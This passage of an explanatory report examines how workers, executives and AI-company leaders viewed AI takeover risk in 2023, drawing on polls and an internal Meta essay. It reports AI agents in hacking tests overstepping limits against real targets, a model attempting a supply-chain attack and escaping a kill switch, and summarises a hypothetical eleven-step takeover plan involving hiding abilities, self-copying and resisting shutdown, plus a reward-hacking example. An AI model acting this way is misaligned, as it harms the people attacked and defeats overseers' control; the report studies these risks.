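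The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* lists an incident in which agents in one of the institute's own routine hacking tests took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organisations. The institute later examined why one model, Mythos 5, had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on.

These incidents are the warning shots that Carlsmith described, and they support one fear from 2023, that more capable systems would get past the limits people set and do things nobody had asked for. They are weaker evidence that AI systems seek power. The Hugging Face and AI Security Institute incidents both happened in tests that involved hacking, so the models were already looking for ways to break in. Overstepping the boundaries of such a task is different from trying to gain control over people. The incidents also don't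 support the belief that LaMDA or Sydney had plans. No sudden takeover happened, and people found out about each incident and were able to respond.

Some of the reassurances of 2023 have held up better than others. People can no longer take comfort from GPT-4's inability to write an exploit or work unaided. LeCun's off switch still exists, and OpenAI did stop its training. But TechSpot reported in a headline that a kill switch failed during the September escape, and switching off one company's data centre does not undo what a model has already done on another company's computers. LeCun's remark that developers would simply not build an unsafe system also looks optimistic, because OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached its most dangerous level of hacking ability, then strengthened the safeguards and released it.

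Cantrill's argument is now somewhat weaker for software. Constantin reports that in the AI Security Institute's test on its hardest network, the models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools. This is much closer to how Cantrill's engineers found the fault in the voltage regulator than to how GPT-4 repeated a command that had just failed. However, breaking into a network doesn't require arms or legs, and no model had to build anything physical in these tests.

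## What did ordinary employees worry about at work?

Pollsters who surveyed employees about AI in 2023 mostly asked about jobs. Between about a fifth and two fifths of workers feared for their own jobs, depending on the question. Pollsters rarely asked whether employees feared losing control of AI, so the near absence of that fear from workplace surveys is weak evidence that employees didn't have it.

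### Fear of losing a job

In March 2023 Fortune published results from a Harris Poll of nearly 4,000 American adults. *Some workers are worried that ChatGPT will replace their jobs* (Leonhardt, 2023) reports that 56 per cent of workers said their companies had discussed using ChatGPT. Among workers familiar with the chatbot, about 40 per cent were concerned that it would replace their jobs entirely, and 60 per cent were optimistic that this kind of AI would make them more productive.

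The 56 per cent figure doesn't show what the companies discussed, and it would include even a conversation about drafting emails faster. Workers familiar with ChatGPT were also an unusual group that spring, since 74 per cent of them had already used it for a work task. In July, by contrast, YouGov's *AI and Jobs* (2023) found that 55 per cent of all employed Americans never used AI tools in their jobs.

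Fortune's article opens by calling robots taking over the world an "overused, almost eye-roll-inducing sci-fi trope", then says some workers fear it might become their reality. The rest of the article is about chatbots replacing staff. YouGov asked adults whether they had lost work because of AI "taking over" their tasks, and 2 per cent said they had. An employee who told a colleague in 2023 that AI was taking over could easily have meant that people were losing their jobs.

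Other polls found less worry about jobs. In May 2023, 24 per cent of employed Americans were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete, according to trend figures from Quinnipiac University (2026). CNBC/SurveyMonkey's *Workforce Survey May 2023* (2023) also put the figure at 24 per cent. Gallup's *More U.S. Workers Fear Technology Making Their Jobs Obsolete* put it at 22 per cent in August.

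| Poll in 2023 | Who answered | What they feared | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harris Poll, March | Workers familiar with ChatGPT | ChatGPT replacing their job | about 40% |
| Quinnipiac University, May | Employed adults | AI making their job obsolete | 24% |
| CNBC/SurveyMonkey, May | Workers | AI making their job obsolete | 24% |
| YouGov, July | Employed adults | AI costing them their job, hours or pay | 35% |
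| Gallup, August | Employed adults | Technology making their job obsolete | 22% |

The wording probably explains much of the spread. YouGov's question covered cuts to hours and pay, which can affect workers who keep their jobs. The Harris figure leaves out workers who didn't know ChatGPT. Gallup and Quinnipiac interviewed people by telephone, and some people may admit to a worry more readily on YouGov's web form.

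Gallup's poll is the most useful for measuring change, because Gallup had asked much the same question since 2017. The share of workers who feared their jobs would become obsolete had stayed between 13 and 17 per cent, then rose from 15 per cent in 2021 to 22 per cent in 2023. Nearly all of the rise came from college graduates, whose share went from 8 to 20 per cent, while the share among workers without a degree hardly moved from 24 per cent. That fits the arrival of a program that writes reports and computer code, although the question mentioned only "technology". The 2023 result came from just 491 employed people and had a margin of error of 5 points (Gallup, 2023), so the exact size of the rise is uncertain.

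Gallup's respondents worried more about losing benefits (31 per cent) than about technology making their jobs obsolete. Among those with household incomes below 50,000 dollars, 36 per cent feared obsolescence, compared with 17 per cent of those with 100,000 or more. But the poorer group also worried more about layoffs, shorter hours and every other risk on Gallup's list, so much of the difference may come from ordinary insecurity about work.

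Workers in some industries were much more worried than average. In the CNBC/SurveyMonkey poll, 51 per cent of people in advertising and marketing feared that AI would soon take their jobs. But the Stanford economist Nick Bloom thought the real risk over the next three to five years was to fully remote, fairly low-level work such as call centres, data entry and payroll (Thier, 2023, *Thanks to A.I., workers are struggling with “FOBO”*).

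### Leaders and front-line staff

For *AI at Work* (2023), the management consultancy Boston Consulting Group (BCG) surveyed 12,898 people in 18 countries, from executives to front-line staff. Respondents ranked their feelings about AI's effect on work, and BCG counted each person's top two. The answers differed sharply by seniority.

| | Leaders | Managers | Front-line staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimism among top two feelings | 62% | 54% | 42% |
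| Concern among top two feelings | 22% | 28% | 39% |
| Use generative AI at least weekly | 80% | 46% | 20% |

Among all respondents, 52 per cent put optimism in their top two feelings and 30 per cent put concern in theirs. These totals make a typical workforce look more optimistic than it was, because front-line staff, the most concerned group, made up only 28 per cent of respondents. BCG corrected for this in its figures on AI use by assuming a workforce of 85 per cent front-line staff, 10 per cent managers and 5 per cent leaders. The same weights would raise concern to 37 per cent (0.85 × 39 + 0.10 × 28 + 0.05 × 22) and lower optimism to 44 per cent.

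Part of the gap between ranks may come from experience with the tools. Among regular users of any rank, 62 per cent were optimistic and 22 per cent were concerned, the same shares as among leaders, while 42 per cent of people who had never used generative AI were concerned. Using AI may reassure people, or people who already like it may be more likely to use it. Leaders also have less reason to fear job cuts that they would decide on themselves.

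Staff were also doubtful about their employers' use of AI. Sixty-eight per cent of leaders felt confident that their organisation used AI responsibly, but only 29 per cent of front-line staff thought their company had adequate measures to ensure responsible use. Fourteen per cent of front-line staff had received training for the changes AI would bring, compared with 44 per cent of leaders. "Responsible" could cover privacy, bias, mistakes or layoffs, so these doubts are not evidence that staff feared AI would escape control. BCG (2023) also reported that 71 per cent of respondents thought the rewards of generative AI outweighed its risks. BCG earns money advising companies on technology, and it recommends in the report more experiments with AI, more training and a "responsible AI program".

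The difference by rank was less clear in a poll by CivicScience. Among people with an opinion, 44 per cent of those in professional and managerial jobs were "very concerned" about AI tools like ChatGPT, the same share as in service jobs. People in computer, technical and medical jobs were the least likely to be very concerned. But CivicScience asked about concern in general, and a manager can worry about AI without worrying about its use at work.

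### What people said in open discussion

In July 2023, researchers at Google and the consultancy Gemic held three-hour workshops where office workers could raise topics that a survey might not ask about. The 54 participants came from advertising, business communications, education, journalism, law, mental health and software development. *How Knowledge Workers Think Generative AI Will (Not) Transform Their Industries* (Woodruff, Shelby and colleagues, 2023) reports that participants heard a short introduction to generative AI, then wrote on cards about important changes they expected in their industry, whether or not those changes involved AI.

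Most participants thought of generative AI as a tool for dull work, such as release notes or routine emails, with a person checking the results. They expected some job losses, mainly at entry level, but many thought their own jobs were fairly safe. Therapists were more worried about cheap online counselling services than about chatbots. A software engineer who had changed careers to earn more feared that her skills would soon be ones "that everyone can have". One journalist was "very afraid" of having to find another career.

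Employees had clearly seen the news coverage. A lawyer said Goldman Sachs had estimated that AI would take 300 million jobs, and a colleague worked out that this meant laying off the whole United States. The estimate was actually for the whole world, and it counted jobs at risk of automation. Another lawyer said that such forecasts were usually wrong, but that "you get very scared by that headline" anyway.

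The discussions occasionally came close to takeover. Someone in advertising described an AI team that made and released a whole campaign without anyone's consent, and called it "still pretty sci-fi". Another person feared that AI would be misused to make propaganda so convincing that nobody would know what was real, which "could be the doom of us". A software developer said that many colleagues "get scared" by AI, without saying what scared them, and added that such people were perhaps not evolving fast enough. Someone with a more dramatic fear might well keep quiet in an office where people take that view.

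Participants in every group relied on human review to keep AI in a subordinate role. Woodruff and colleagues point out that this confidence may be misplaced. People make many errors when they check a computer's output, and a rule requiring them to check can create a false sense of security. The problem resembles the passive loss of control described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though the participants were thinking of invented legal cases and off-brand advertisements.

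The workshops are weak evidence that office workers had no fear of a takeover. The cards covered only the next one or two years and the participant's own industry, and only the last few minutes were set aside for AI's effects outside work. The introduction covered 15 ideas, including bias, falsehoods and breaches of privacy, but not takeover. Participants also knew that Google was involved. Each industry had only one group, and all the groups were in American cities, so the workshops can't show how common the participants' views were.

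### Did anyone ask employees about loss of control?

The main workplace surveys of 2023 don't seem to have included a question about an AI takeover. Gallup asked workers about six worries: obsolescence, layoffs, lower pay, reduced benefits, shorter hours and jobs moving overseas. BCG's published results cover feelings, job loss, training, responsible use and regulation. YouGov published six questions from its July survey, none of them about loss of control, and left 42 others unpublished. Fortune's account of the Harris Poll doesn't mention such a question either. Among the published questions, the closest an employee could come to reporting a fear of rogue AI was perhaps to tell BCG that they felt "concern".

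Morning Consult's *National Tracking Poll #2304010* (2023), which reports results by employment, gives a better idea of what employees would have said. It surveyed 2,203 adults on 3–6 April, shortly after the pause letter. The table shows the share who were very or somewhat concerned.

| | AI thinking and acting outside human input | AI posing an existential threat to humans |
|---|---|---|
| Private-sector employees (715) | 64% | 65% |
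| Government employees (163) | 70% | 69% |
| All adults (2,203) | 63% | 63% |

Employees were about as concerned as everyone else. The slightly higher figures for government staff come from too few people to mean much. The survey strongly prompted concern, because Morning Consult had just told respondents that Musk, Wozniak and others wanted a pause. Fifty-three per cent of the private-sector employees had not used an AI application in the past month, so many were presumably judging from the news.

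In the Morning Consult poll, nearly two thirds of respondents said they were concerned about AI acting on its own, which suggests that employees weren't worried only about their jobs. The poll was national, so it can't show whether employees raised this concern at work.

### Why more people feared for humanity than for their own jobs

In July 2023, 35 per cent of American workers were concerned that they would lose their job, hours or pay because of AI. That was a smaller share than the 46 per cent of adults who had told YouGov in April that they were concerned AI would end the human race.

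The April YouGov sample, unlike the other, included retired and unemployed people. This is unlikely to explain the gap, because employees and other adults answered similarly in Morning Consult's poll. The gap also appears within Quinnipiac's May poll. The Hill's *Most in new survey say AI could threaten humanity* (2023) reports that 54 per cent of adults in that poll thought AI would threaten humanity, more than twice the share of employed people who were concerned about their own jobs.

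When asked about work, people were also more likely to expect or worry about AI's effects on workers in general than on themselves. Pew Research Center's *AI in Hiring and Evaluating Workers*, published in April 2023, found that about six in ten Americans expected AI to have a major impact on workers generally, but only 28 per cent expected a major effect on themselves. *U.S. Workers Assess the Impacts of Artificial Intelligence on Jobs* (2024), from the Heldrich Center at Rutgers University, reports that in November 2023, 71 per cent of American workers were concerned about AI's impact on jobs. Fewer employed people, 41 per cent, were concerned about their own job security.

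A worker can be right to expect both that AI will reduce the number of jobs and that they will keep their own. If AI eliminated one job in ten, both predictions would be correct for nine workers in ten. The same reasoning doesn't apply to extinction, because it would kill everyone.

A more likely explanation is that people know a lot about their own jobs. A therapist or a lawyer can list what a chatbot would get wrong, so they have grounds for saying "not concerned". Hardly anyone knows as much about human extinction, so "somewhat concerned" is an easy answer. Gallup also asked workers about "the near future", while YouGov's extinction question had no deadline, so a person could expect to reach retirement safely and still worry about what came later.

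Worries about jobs and extinction have not moved together since. YouGov found 35 per cent of workers concerned about their own job or hours in July 2023, March 2024 and June 2025, and 34 per cent in August 2024. Concern about extinction fell from 46 per cent in April 2023 to 37 per cent in March 2025, then rose to 43 per cent that June. This suggests that fear of a takeover was not mainly a more dramatic form of job anxiety.

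In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of employed Americans concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete rose from 21 per cent in April 2025 to 30 per cent in March 2026. Tamilla Triantoro, a professor of business analytics at Quinnipiac, said in the poll release that people seemed more willing to predict a tougher job market than to picture themselves losing out in it.

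## What did chief executives and technology heads believe?

In BCG's 2023 survey, leaders were far more optimistic about AI at work than front-line staff were. Yet in a June 2023 poll at a Yale University event, 42 per cent of the chief executives surveyed said AI had the potential to destroy humanity within ten years. Headlines about the poll overstated what it showed about business opinion.

### The Yale poll

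Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a management professor at Yale, runs the Yale CEO Summit, a regular meeting for the heads of large companies. On 12 June 2023, two weeks after the extinction statement, he held an online summit on AI. Matt Egan reported for CNN, in *42% of CEOs say AI could destroy humanity*, that 119 chief executives answered the summit's poll, including the heads of Walmart, Coca-Cola, Xerox and Zoom. The table shows their answers. The head counts in the last column are calculated from the rounded percentages, assuming that all 119 gave an answer.

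| Could AI destroy humanity? | Share | People |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, in five years | 8% | 9 or 10 |
| Yes, in ten years | 34% | 40 or 41 |
| Never, and "not worried" | 58% | 69 |

Taylor's headline in Fortune reported this as almost half of chief executives who "fear" that AI could destroy humanity, but saying that something could happen is much weaker than saying you fear it. The answer options also jumped from ten years to never. An executive who thought the danger was real but fifty years away had no good option, and may well have picked "never" because that option included "not worried".

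These figures do not suggest that chief executives were more frightened than the public. Their 42 per cent falls between the AI Policy Institute's 76 per cent, for a threat with no deadline, and Rethink Priorities' 9 per cent, for extinction being at least moderately likely within ten years. One would expect a figure in between from a question with a short deadline but a very low threshold for agreement.

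In a second question, 42 per cent of the executives told Yale that the potential catastrophe of AI was overstated and 58 per cent said it was not. The same share, 58 per cent, said AI could never destroy humanity. The two shares add up to 116 per cent, so if everyone answered both questions, at least 16 per cent (19 people) must have said both that AI could never destroy humanity and that the potential catastrophe was not overstated.

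The two answers can be consistent, because "catastrophe" might mean mass unemployment or widespread disinformation, which humanity would survive. Some guests may also have answered quickly without comparing the questions.

The overlap depends on CNN having reported the second question correctly. *At Yale CEO Event Honoring Steven Spielberg, Little Consensus On AI Future*, an account of the same event in the business magazine Chief Executive, reports that 42 per cent thought AI could have catastrophic implications and 58 per cent thought it could not. If that is right, the same 58 per cent could have given both reassuring answers, without anyone combining "never" with "not overstated". CNN's version is more likely because it would match another of Yale's questions, which asked whether the opportunity from AI was overstated. Both accounts report that 87 per cent said it was not.

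Sonnenfeld, Romer and colleagues (2023), in *True believers, profiteers, and curious creators*, report that 71 per cent of the executives thought their own businesses were investing too little in AI. Combined with the share who thought AI could destroy humanity within ten years, this means at least 13 per cent held both views. That isn't necessarily hypocritical, because a restaurant chain that stops buying AI does almost nothing to reduce the risk of extinction but may lose customers to one that carries on.

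### Why a nine-point margin is too small

For a random sample of 119 people, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about nine points:

1.96 × √(0.42 × 0.58 ÷ 119) ≈ 0.09

That would put the true figure between about 33 and 51 per cent, but the formula accounts only for random sampling error. These people were not a random sample, because Sonnenfeld's institute had invited them and they had chosen to attend an event about AI.

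Many guests also didn't answer the poll. Sonnenfeld and Tian (2023), in *Speculative headlines about artificial intelligence are missing the point*, put the number of chief executives at the summit at 200, so about 80 didn't respond. With their answers, the share who saw a danger within ten years could have been anywhere from 25 per cent, if all 80 had said "never", to about 65 per cent, if all 80 had seen one. Neither extreme is likely, but the range is twice as wide as the nine-point margin implies, and it applies only to the people at the event, not to chief executives in general.

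The setting may have influenced the answers too. *Yale CEO Summit June 2023* (Rajiv, 2023), a blog post based on the organisers' summary, lists Sam Altman and Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of the AI industry, among the participants. Guests who had just listened to a discussion of the dangers might have rated them more highly than they otherwise would have.

Chief Executive's *New Polls Suggest Big-Company CEOs Rethinking Digital Regulation* reports that at a later summit, in 2024, 96 per cent of the executives called a law protecting internet platforms obsolete, and all who voted favoured a bill on children's safety online. The margin-of-error formula gives zero for a unanimous vote, because one of the shares it multiplies is zero, but the vote does not show that every chief executive in America supported the bill.

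Sonnenfeld told CNN that the 2023 results were "pretty dark and alarming". Two weeks later he and his co-authors complained that the media had seized on the 42 per cent and ignored the executives' more nuanced views. By then, Sonnenfeld and Tian had published many of the executives' comments, which were mostly about uses of AI. Xerox's chief said AI had cut technicians' visits to customers by more than 40 per cent. Peter Orszag, the incoming head of the investment bank Lazard, was worried about clients' confidential information and had put all AI tools behind the bank's firewall. The head of AccuWeather said his forecasters had just lowered the model's temperature forecasts by hand, because the model could not have accounted for smoke from Canadian forest fires.

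None of the executives quoted there talked about AI escaping control. But Sonnenfeld and Tian set out to counter the alarming headlines with practical examples, so they had little reason to include anyone who did.

### Sonnenfeld's five groups

Sonnenfeld told CNN that business leaders fell into five camps that were "talking past each other". In their essay, he and his colleagues sort experts in government, universities and the media, as well as business, into the same camps.

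| Group | Position | Examples in the essay |
|---|---|---|
| Euphoric true believers | AI will do great good, and the fears are foolish | Yann LeCun; the investor Marc Andreessen |
| Commercial profiteers | There is money to be made quickly | Start-ups with little more than a concept |
| Curious creators | If something is technically possible, build it | Large firms finding specific uses for AI |
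| Alarmist activists | The dangers call for strong restrictions | Geoffrey Hinton; Sam Altman |
| Global governistas | Countries need shared rules, because restraint by one would fail | Senator Richard Blumenthal; the economist Lawrence Summers |

The scheme is a commentator's sketch, with no count of how many people belong to each group. It also mixes beliefs with motives. Altman sells AI and warns about it, so he could fit either the profiteer or the alarmist group. The investor Roger McNamee is listed as an alarmist, but his complaints at the summit were about privacy, copyright, monopoly and the poor finances of AI companies. The label "AI alarmist" therefore doesn't establish that someone feared a takeover.

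In the scheme, fear of takeover is less common than worry about AI in general. According to Sonnenfeld and colleagues, governistas such as Summers, who expect AI to disrupt professional work, consider the idea that it will enslave or wipe out humans absurd and a distraction. The scheme has no obvious place for the executives who thought AI might destroy humanity but still wanted to buy more of it.

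### What technology heads told Gartner

Gartner's *CIOs and AI fears* reports the research and advisory firm's poll of 114 chief information officers (CIOs), who run their companies' computing and often have to make new AI tools work. Gartner didn't date the poll, but one question quotes the extinction statement, so it can't be earlier than 30 May 2023. The report appears among several about planning for 2024 in Gartner's *One-Minute Insights*, a list of such reports that seems to run from newest to oldest, so the poll most likely dates from the second half of 2023. The answers may have come in over several months, as they did for *The Future of Cybersecurity*, a 2022 report in the same series.

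| Subject | CIOs' answers |
|---|---|
| AI's effect on humanity in their lifetime | 69% positive, 11% negative |
| AI eliminating jobs | 79% had some fear (46% slight, 27% moderate) |
| Losing control of AI systems | 90% had some concern (50% slight) |
| AI as an existential threat | 72% slightly or moderately concerned, 19% not at all |
| The extinction statement | 67% agreed, 20% disagreed |

The 90 per cent figure includes the half of all respondents who were only slightly worried about losing control of AI systems; the other 40 per cent were more worried than that. The question asked about losing control of the systems "as they become more advanced", which could cover anything from a customer service bot that makes unauthorised promises to a takeover. Still, more CIOs had some concern about control than about jobs.

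By subtraction, only about 9 per cent of the CIOs were more than moderately concerned about the existential threat. Since 67 per cent agreed with the extinction statement, at least 58 per cent must have agreed that the risk should be a global priority while feeling no more than moderate concern. Agreeing didn't commit them to doing anything, and even a small chance of extinction could deserve priority. In Rethink Priorities' June 2023 poll, 59 per cent of American adults agreed with the same statement. With only 114 CIOs, the eight-point difference could easily be chance.

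Gartner also quotes five CIOs on what they feared most. Three described misuse by criminals, corrupt governments or people with political aims, and one described jobs disappearing faster than workers could retrain. Only one mentioned control, fearing an "inability to first regulate it and then later inability to control it".

These CIOs belonged to Gartner's online community and volunteered to answer, so, like the guests at Yale, they were not a random sample. The poll is still more informative in one respect, because respondents could say how worried they were. It suggests that a typical technology head took the danger seriously enough to endorse a warning but was not very alarmed.

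### The leaders of the AI companies

Executives who looked to AI companies for guidance would have heard conflicting views. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, which Time described as the three most cutting-edge laboratories, had all signed the extinction statement. Earlier in 2023, Altman had said in an interview that the bad case was "lights-out for all of us".

The signatories of the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* include Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, and James Manyika, a senior vice president at Google. But Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) noted that nobody from Meta had signed, and CIO Dive found no signatories from Amazon.

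The heads of the largest technology companies mostly played down the danger. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told WIRED in June 2023 that he was "not at all worried" about artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that rivals people at nearly everything, arriving at all or arriving fast. His chief technology officer had signed the statement a few weeks earlier. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had answered "more hysterical" in 2016 when asked whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, called the idea of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, and said in December 2023 that AI was much more likely to save people than to destroy them. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips for training large models, told the New Yorker that AI worked no differently from a microwave oven.

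Google's position was less clear. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said on American television in April 2023 that the downside of AI was that humanity might eventually lose control of it. In May, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, spoke of an "existential risk", which he defined as very many people being harmed or killed. He was mostly thinking of misuse, but a non-specialist who heard both men could easily have thought they were describing the same danger.

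### Were the warnings marketing?

Some critics thought the laboratories were warning of extinction to sell their products, because a system that could end the world would seem very powerful to customers and investors. Sonnenfeld and colleagues make this charge more cautiously. They find it hard to tell whether industry alarmists are sincere, and point out that talk of extinction attracts a lot of attention and can attract investment too. Their evidence includes their own summit, where the 42 per cent figure got far more coverage than their account of how companies were using AI.

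In another version, the warning is insurance against later blame. The marketing professor Scott Galloway, in *Techno Narcissism*, imagines Dr Frankenstein announcing that he is worried about his monster so that he can say "I told you so" when it starts throwing children into lakes. Galloway still thinks there are plausible ways for AI to do terrible damage.

If fear of extinction sold AI, the other companies selling it would probably have spread that fear too. Yet Nvidia gained more from the boom than almost anyone, and Huang compared the product to a kitchen appliance. This argument works well against the claim that the whole industry was behind the story, but less well against the same claim about the laboratories alone, because a young company trying to prove that its model is the most powerful has more to gain from awe than Amazon does.

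Altman's history also counts against the idea that the fear was invented to sell ChatGPT. In February 2015, months before he co-founded OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". By November 2023, when he had a very successful product to sell, he said he didn't think everyone would go extinct. A cynic could answer that he used the fear while he needed attention and dropped it once regulators began to listen. But he may also have changed his mind, or investors may have pressed him to sound reassuring.

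Many signatories of the statement had no AI product to promote, including university researchers, the climate campaigner Bill McKibben, and Hinton, who had left Google. Marketing can't explain their warnings, and Hinton could be right even if Altman was insincere.

A company's sacrifices are better evidence of its leaders' sincerity than their statements are. OpenAI paused training twice in 2026 and lost time in a race with its competitors, but it paused only after models had escaped. In 2023, none of the three laboratories stopped developing AI because of the danger its leader had described.

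The warnings don't seem to have put customers off. Most chief executives polled at Yale wanted to invest more in AI two weeks after its makers had compared it to nuclear war. The poll can't show whether the warnings made AI more attractive to them or whether they would have wanted it anyway.

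## How was takeover argued about inside companies?

In the spring of 2023 Michael Tontchev, a Meta employee, wrote a long introduction to AI risk and shared it with his colleagues. Few other documents show in such detail how someone argued at work that AI might take over. He then posted it on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. The forum's index of writing for outsiders, *AI Safety Public Materials*, dates the post to 1 June 2023 and gives a reading time of 74 minutes. When the user JakubK asked for good overviews, Tontchev recommended it as "the note I wrote internally at Meta". The public version opens with the extinction statement, which was then two days old, so colleagues who read an earlier draft probably didn't see that part.

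Meta was not an obvious place for such a document. In January, its employees had circulated memos asking the company to approve AI products faster, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2023). Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, thought the fear of takeover was ridiculous. Tontchev still quoted LeCun on the "new Renaissance" that AI might bring.

### From GPT-4 to something that outwits people

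Tontchev begins by agreeing with readers who are tired of alarm about technology. He gives the examples of Socrates, who worried that writing would ruin people's memories, and horse breeders, who found other jobs. He then goes through what GPT-4 could do, including its exam results, but puts more weight on abilities nobody had planned. GPT-2, for example, learned to translate English into French although only 10 of the 40,000 megabytes of its training text were French. Tontchev concedes that some abilities that seem to appear suddenly in larger models look gradual if researchers score them differently.

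He thought it very unlikely that GPT-4 itself would turn out to match people at everything, but he argued that a later system would. The brain is a physical object, he reasoned, so human-level intelligence must be physically possible, and companies have every reason to build it because it would make so much else cheaper. He guessed from the growth in chips, money and research that it could arrive in 10 to 30 years. He saw no reason for progress to stop at the human level, and used the board game Go as his example. In 1997 the best Go program beat an 11-year-old. As late as September 2015 no program had beaten a professional in a fair game, but in March 2016 a program beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one.

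The argument that a takeover could be sudden rests on a calculation that Tontchev took from the blogger Scott Alexander. Suppose an AI system works on AI research and makes its first breakthrough after nine days, and each breakthrough cuts the wait for the next one by a tenth. The waits, in days, add up to

9 + 8.1 + 7.29 + … = 9 ÷ (1 − 0.9) = 90

A system that started on 1 January would be making breakthroughs every second by about the end of March, unless it reached a physical limit first. When Tontchev assumed only four breakthroughs a year at the start, the explosion still happened in less than three years.

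Nearly all of this follows from the assumption that breakthroughs don't get harder to find. If each one took about 11 per cent more work than the last, the extra difficulty would cancel the extra speed, and the system would keep making one every nine days. Experiments that need new chips or months of training would slow it further. Grace had made a similar point about feedback loops the year before. Tontchev accepted that nobody could promise a timetable but still thought an explosion within years was a serious possibility.

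### Wrong goals and a plan in eleven steps

Tontchev splits misalignment into two problems. Outer alignment means choosing the right objective to train a system on. One of his examples is a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded it for speed and penalised it for hitting its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers on the back. Inner alignment means getting the system to learn the objective that its developers chose. He illustrates this with evolution, which selected people for having descendants but produced people who enjoy sex and use contraception.

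From there he follows Bostrom's argument that a system with almost any goal would have reason to gather resources and avoid being switched off. He also writes an eleven-step plan from the point of view of a hostile superhuman AI. The AI wins people's trust, hides some of its abilities, copies itself, breaks into other computers and eventually builds microscopic machines that could kill everyone at once. He tells readers not to get attached to any particular step. That is sensible, but it makes the scenario hard to criticise, because finding a flaw in one step rules out only one of thousands of possible plans. Cantrill's objection that engineering takes more than intelligence applies to the microscopic machines, and would apply to most steps that might replace them.

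Sydney's threats did not worry Tontchev much, because the chatbot was not capable enough to act on them. He was more concerned that months of trials had failed to detect the behaviour even though Sydney wasn't trying to hide it, as a more capable system might.

### The 20 per cent estimate

Tontchev's best guess was a 20 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would either wipe out humanity or permanently take away its control over its own future. Unlike Carlsmith, he didn't derive the figure from the steps of his argument, and the two estimates covered different periods. He said that even a 3 to 5 per cent chance would be enormous, given what is at stake.

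To make such odds vivid, he asks colleagues to imagine launching a software feature with a 10 per cent chance of cutting off a city's electricity for a day, including the supply to its traffic lights and life-support machines. Hardly anyone would launch it. The comparison is a good way to show programmers why "probably fine" may not be good enough. But it gives them no reason to believe the 20 per cent, and almost any probability looks alarming when multiplied by the value of humanity's whole future. It also leaves out competition. Holding back the feature would prevent the power cut, but if Meta had stopped work on AI, its rivals would have carried on.

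### The objections he expected

Tontchev answers ten objections. These seven bear most directly on takeover.

| Objection | Tontchev's answer |
|---|---|
| The cleverest people don't run the world | People differ very little in intelligence compared with the gap between them and a superhuman AI |
| A very intelligent AI would understand morality | It could understand human morals without following them |
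| Many AIs would keep one another in check | They might, and people would still have as little say as apes do now |
| People have always controlled their technology | No earlier tool could learn and pursue goals in this way |
| Developers can stop when it looks dangerous | They may not notice in time, and organisations find that kind of restraint hard |
| It is too early to worry | If aliens were due in thirty years, people would start preparing now |
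| Someone can build an off switch | A system might resist being switched off, or switch itself off at once if that earned as much reward |

A reader on LessWrong thought the first objection misstated the argument. According to that reader, having a goal leads an AI to seek power, and intelligence only makes it better at getting it. On that account, a colleague who points out that clever people often have no interest in power has answered the wrong claim. The alien example also has a weakness, because it assumes everyone knows that the aliens are coming and roughly when. A sceptical colleague would dispute that assumption about superhuman AI.

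The ten objections do not include the argument that talk of takeover distracts from harms AI is already causing. Critics were making that argument publicly at the time, and staff at other technology companies were complaining about those harms.

### What 300 reactions can show

Tontchev reported that the note received more than 300 reactions inside Meta, and that several people told him it had convinced them to switch to alignment work. One colleague wrote to him that there were two states of being, "before reading your doc and after". Writing the note also persuaded Tontchev to move to a team working on the safety of generative AI. The post drew less response on LessWrong, where most readers already knew the arguments. It received 83 points and eight comments there.

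Meta had about 77,000 employees that spring, so 300 reactions would be fewer than one for every 200 employees. Nobody outside the company knows how many people opened or finished the note, or what kinds of reaction they left. Colleagues who found it silly had little reason to write and tell the author. The author, reporting on his own work, called the public version an "outreach success".

The note probably did change some people's careers, since changing teams is a large step and Tontchev had no obvious reason to invent the story. But it isn't evidence of what a typical Meta employee believed before or after reading it. The readers who moved into alignment research were presumably engineers with relevant skills, so they are a poor guide to what people in sales or accounts thought. The index on LessWrong lists dozens of other introductions for newcomers, including an elevator pitch and a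 cartoon, but a listing isn't evidence that anyone shared them at work.

### What Google and Microsoft staff objected to

Two news investigations in April 2023 described much larger arguments inside Google and Microsoft. The New York Times interviewed 15 current and former employees for a report reprinted in Communications Today as *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*. Bloomberg interviewed 18 at Google alone for a report reprinted in Insurance Journal as *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023). Both outlets also saw internal documents. The reports describe objections about accuracy, harm to users, bias and haste, but neither mentions an employee objecting that a chatbot might take over.

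Google asked its employees to test Bard shortly before the launch. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that its advice on landing a plane regularly led to a crash, and a third found that its scuba-diving tips could kill someone. In February an employee's note in an internal message group began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the note, and many agreed. Fortune (2023) described a company-wide meeting where someone asked why the first big use of the technology should be search, which is about finding true information. Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, replied that Bard was not search.

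In March two Google reviewers recommended blocking Bard's release because they thought it could cause harm. People familiar with the matter told the New York Times that Jen Gennai, who ran the company's responsible innovation group, removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai said she had corrected wrong assumptions and added risks, and that reviewers weren't meant to decide whether to release an experiment. Senior leaders then approved the release. Months earlier, Gennai had told her staff that a product might not need 99 per cent on "fairness", Google's measure of how far it had reduced bias, and that 80 or 85 might be enough to launch.

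In documents from 2022, long before the public saw Bing's chatbot, Microsoft's ethics staff warned that the technology could fill Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual basis of modern society. After the launch they added that users might become too dependent on the chatbot or think it was human. By then Microsoft had moved most of the team elsewhere, and it laid off the rest in mid-March.

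The Microsoft staff were thinking of people misled by a search engine, which can happen without a superhuman system. Dependence and weaker critical thinking are close to passive loss of control, but the staff didn't call them that, at least in the passages the newspapers described.

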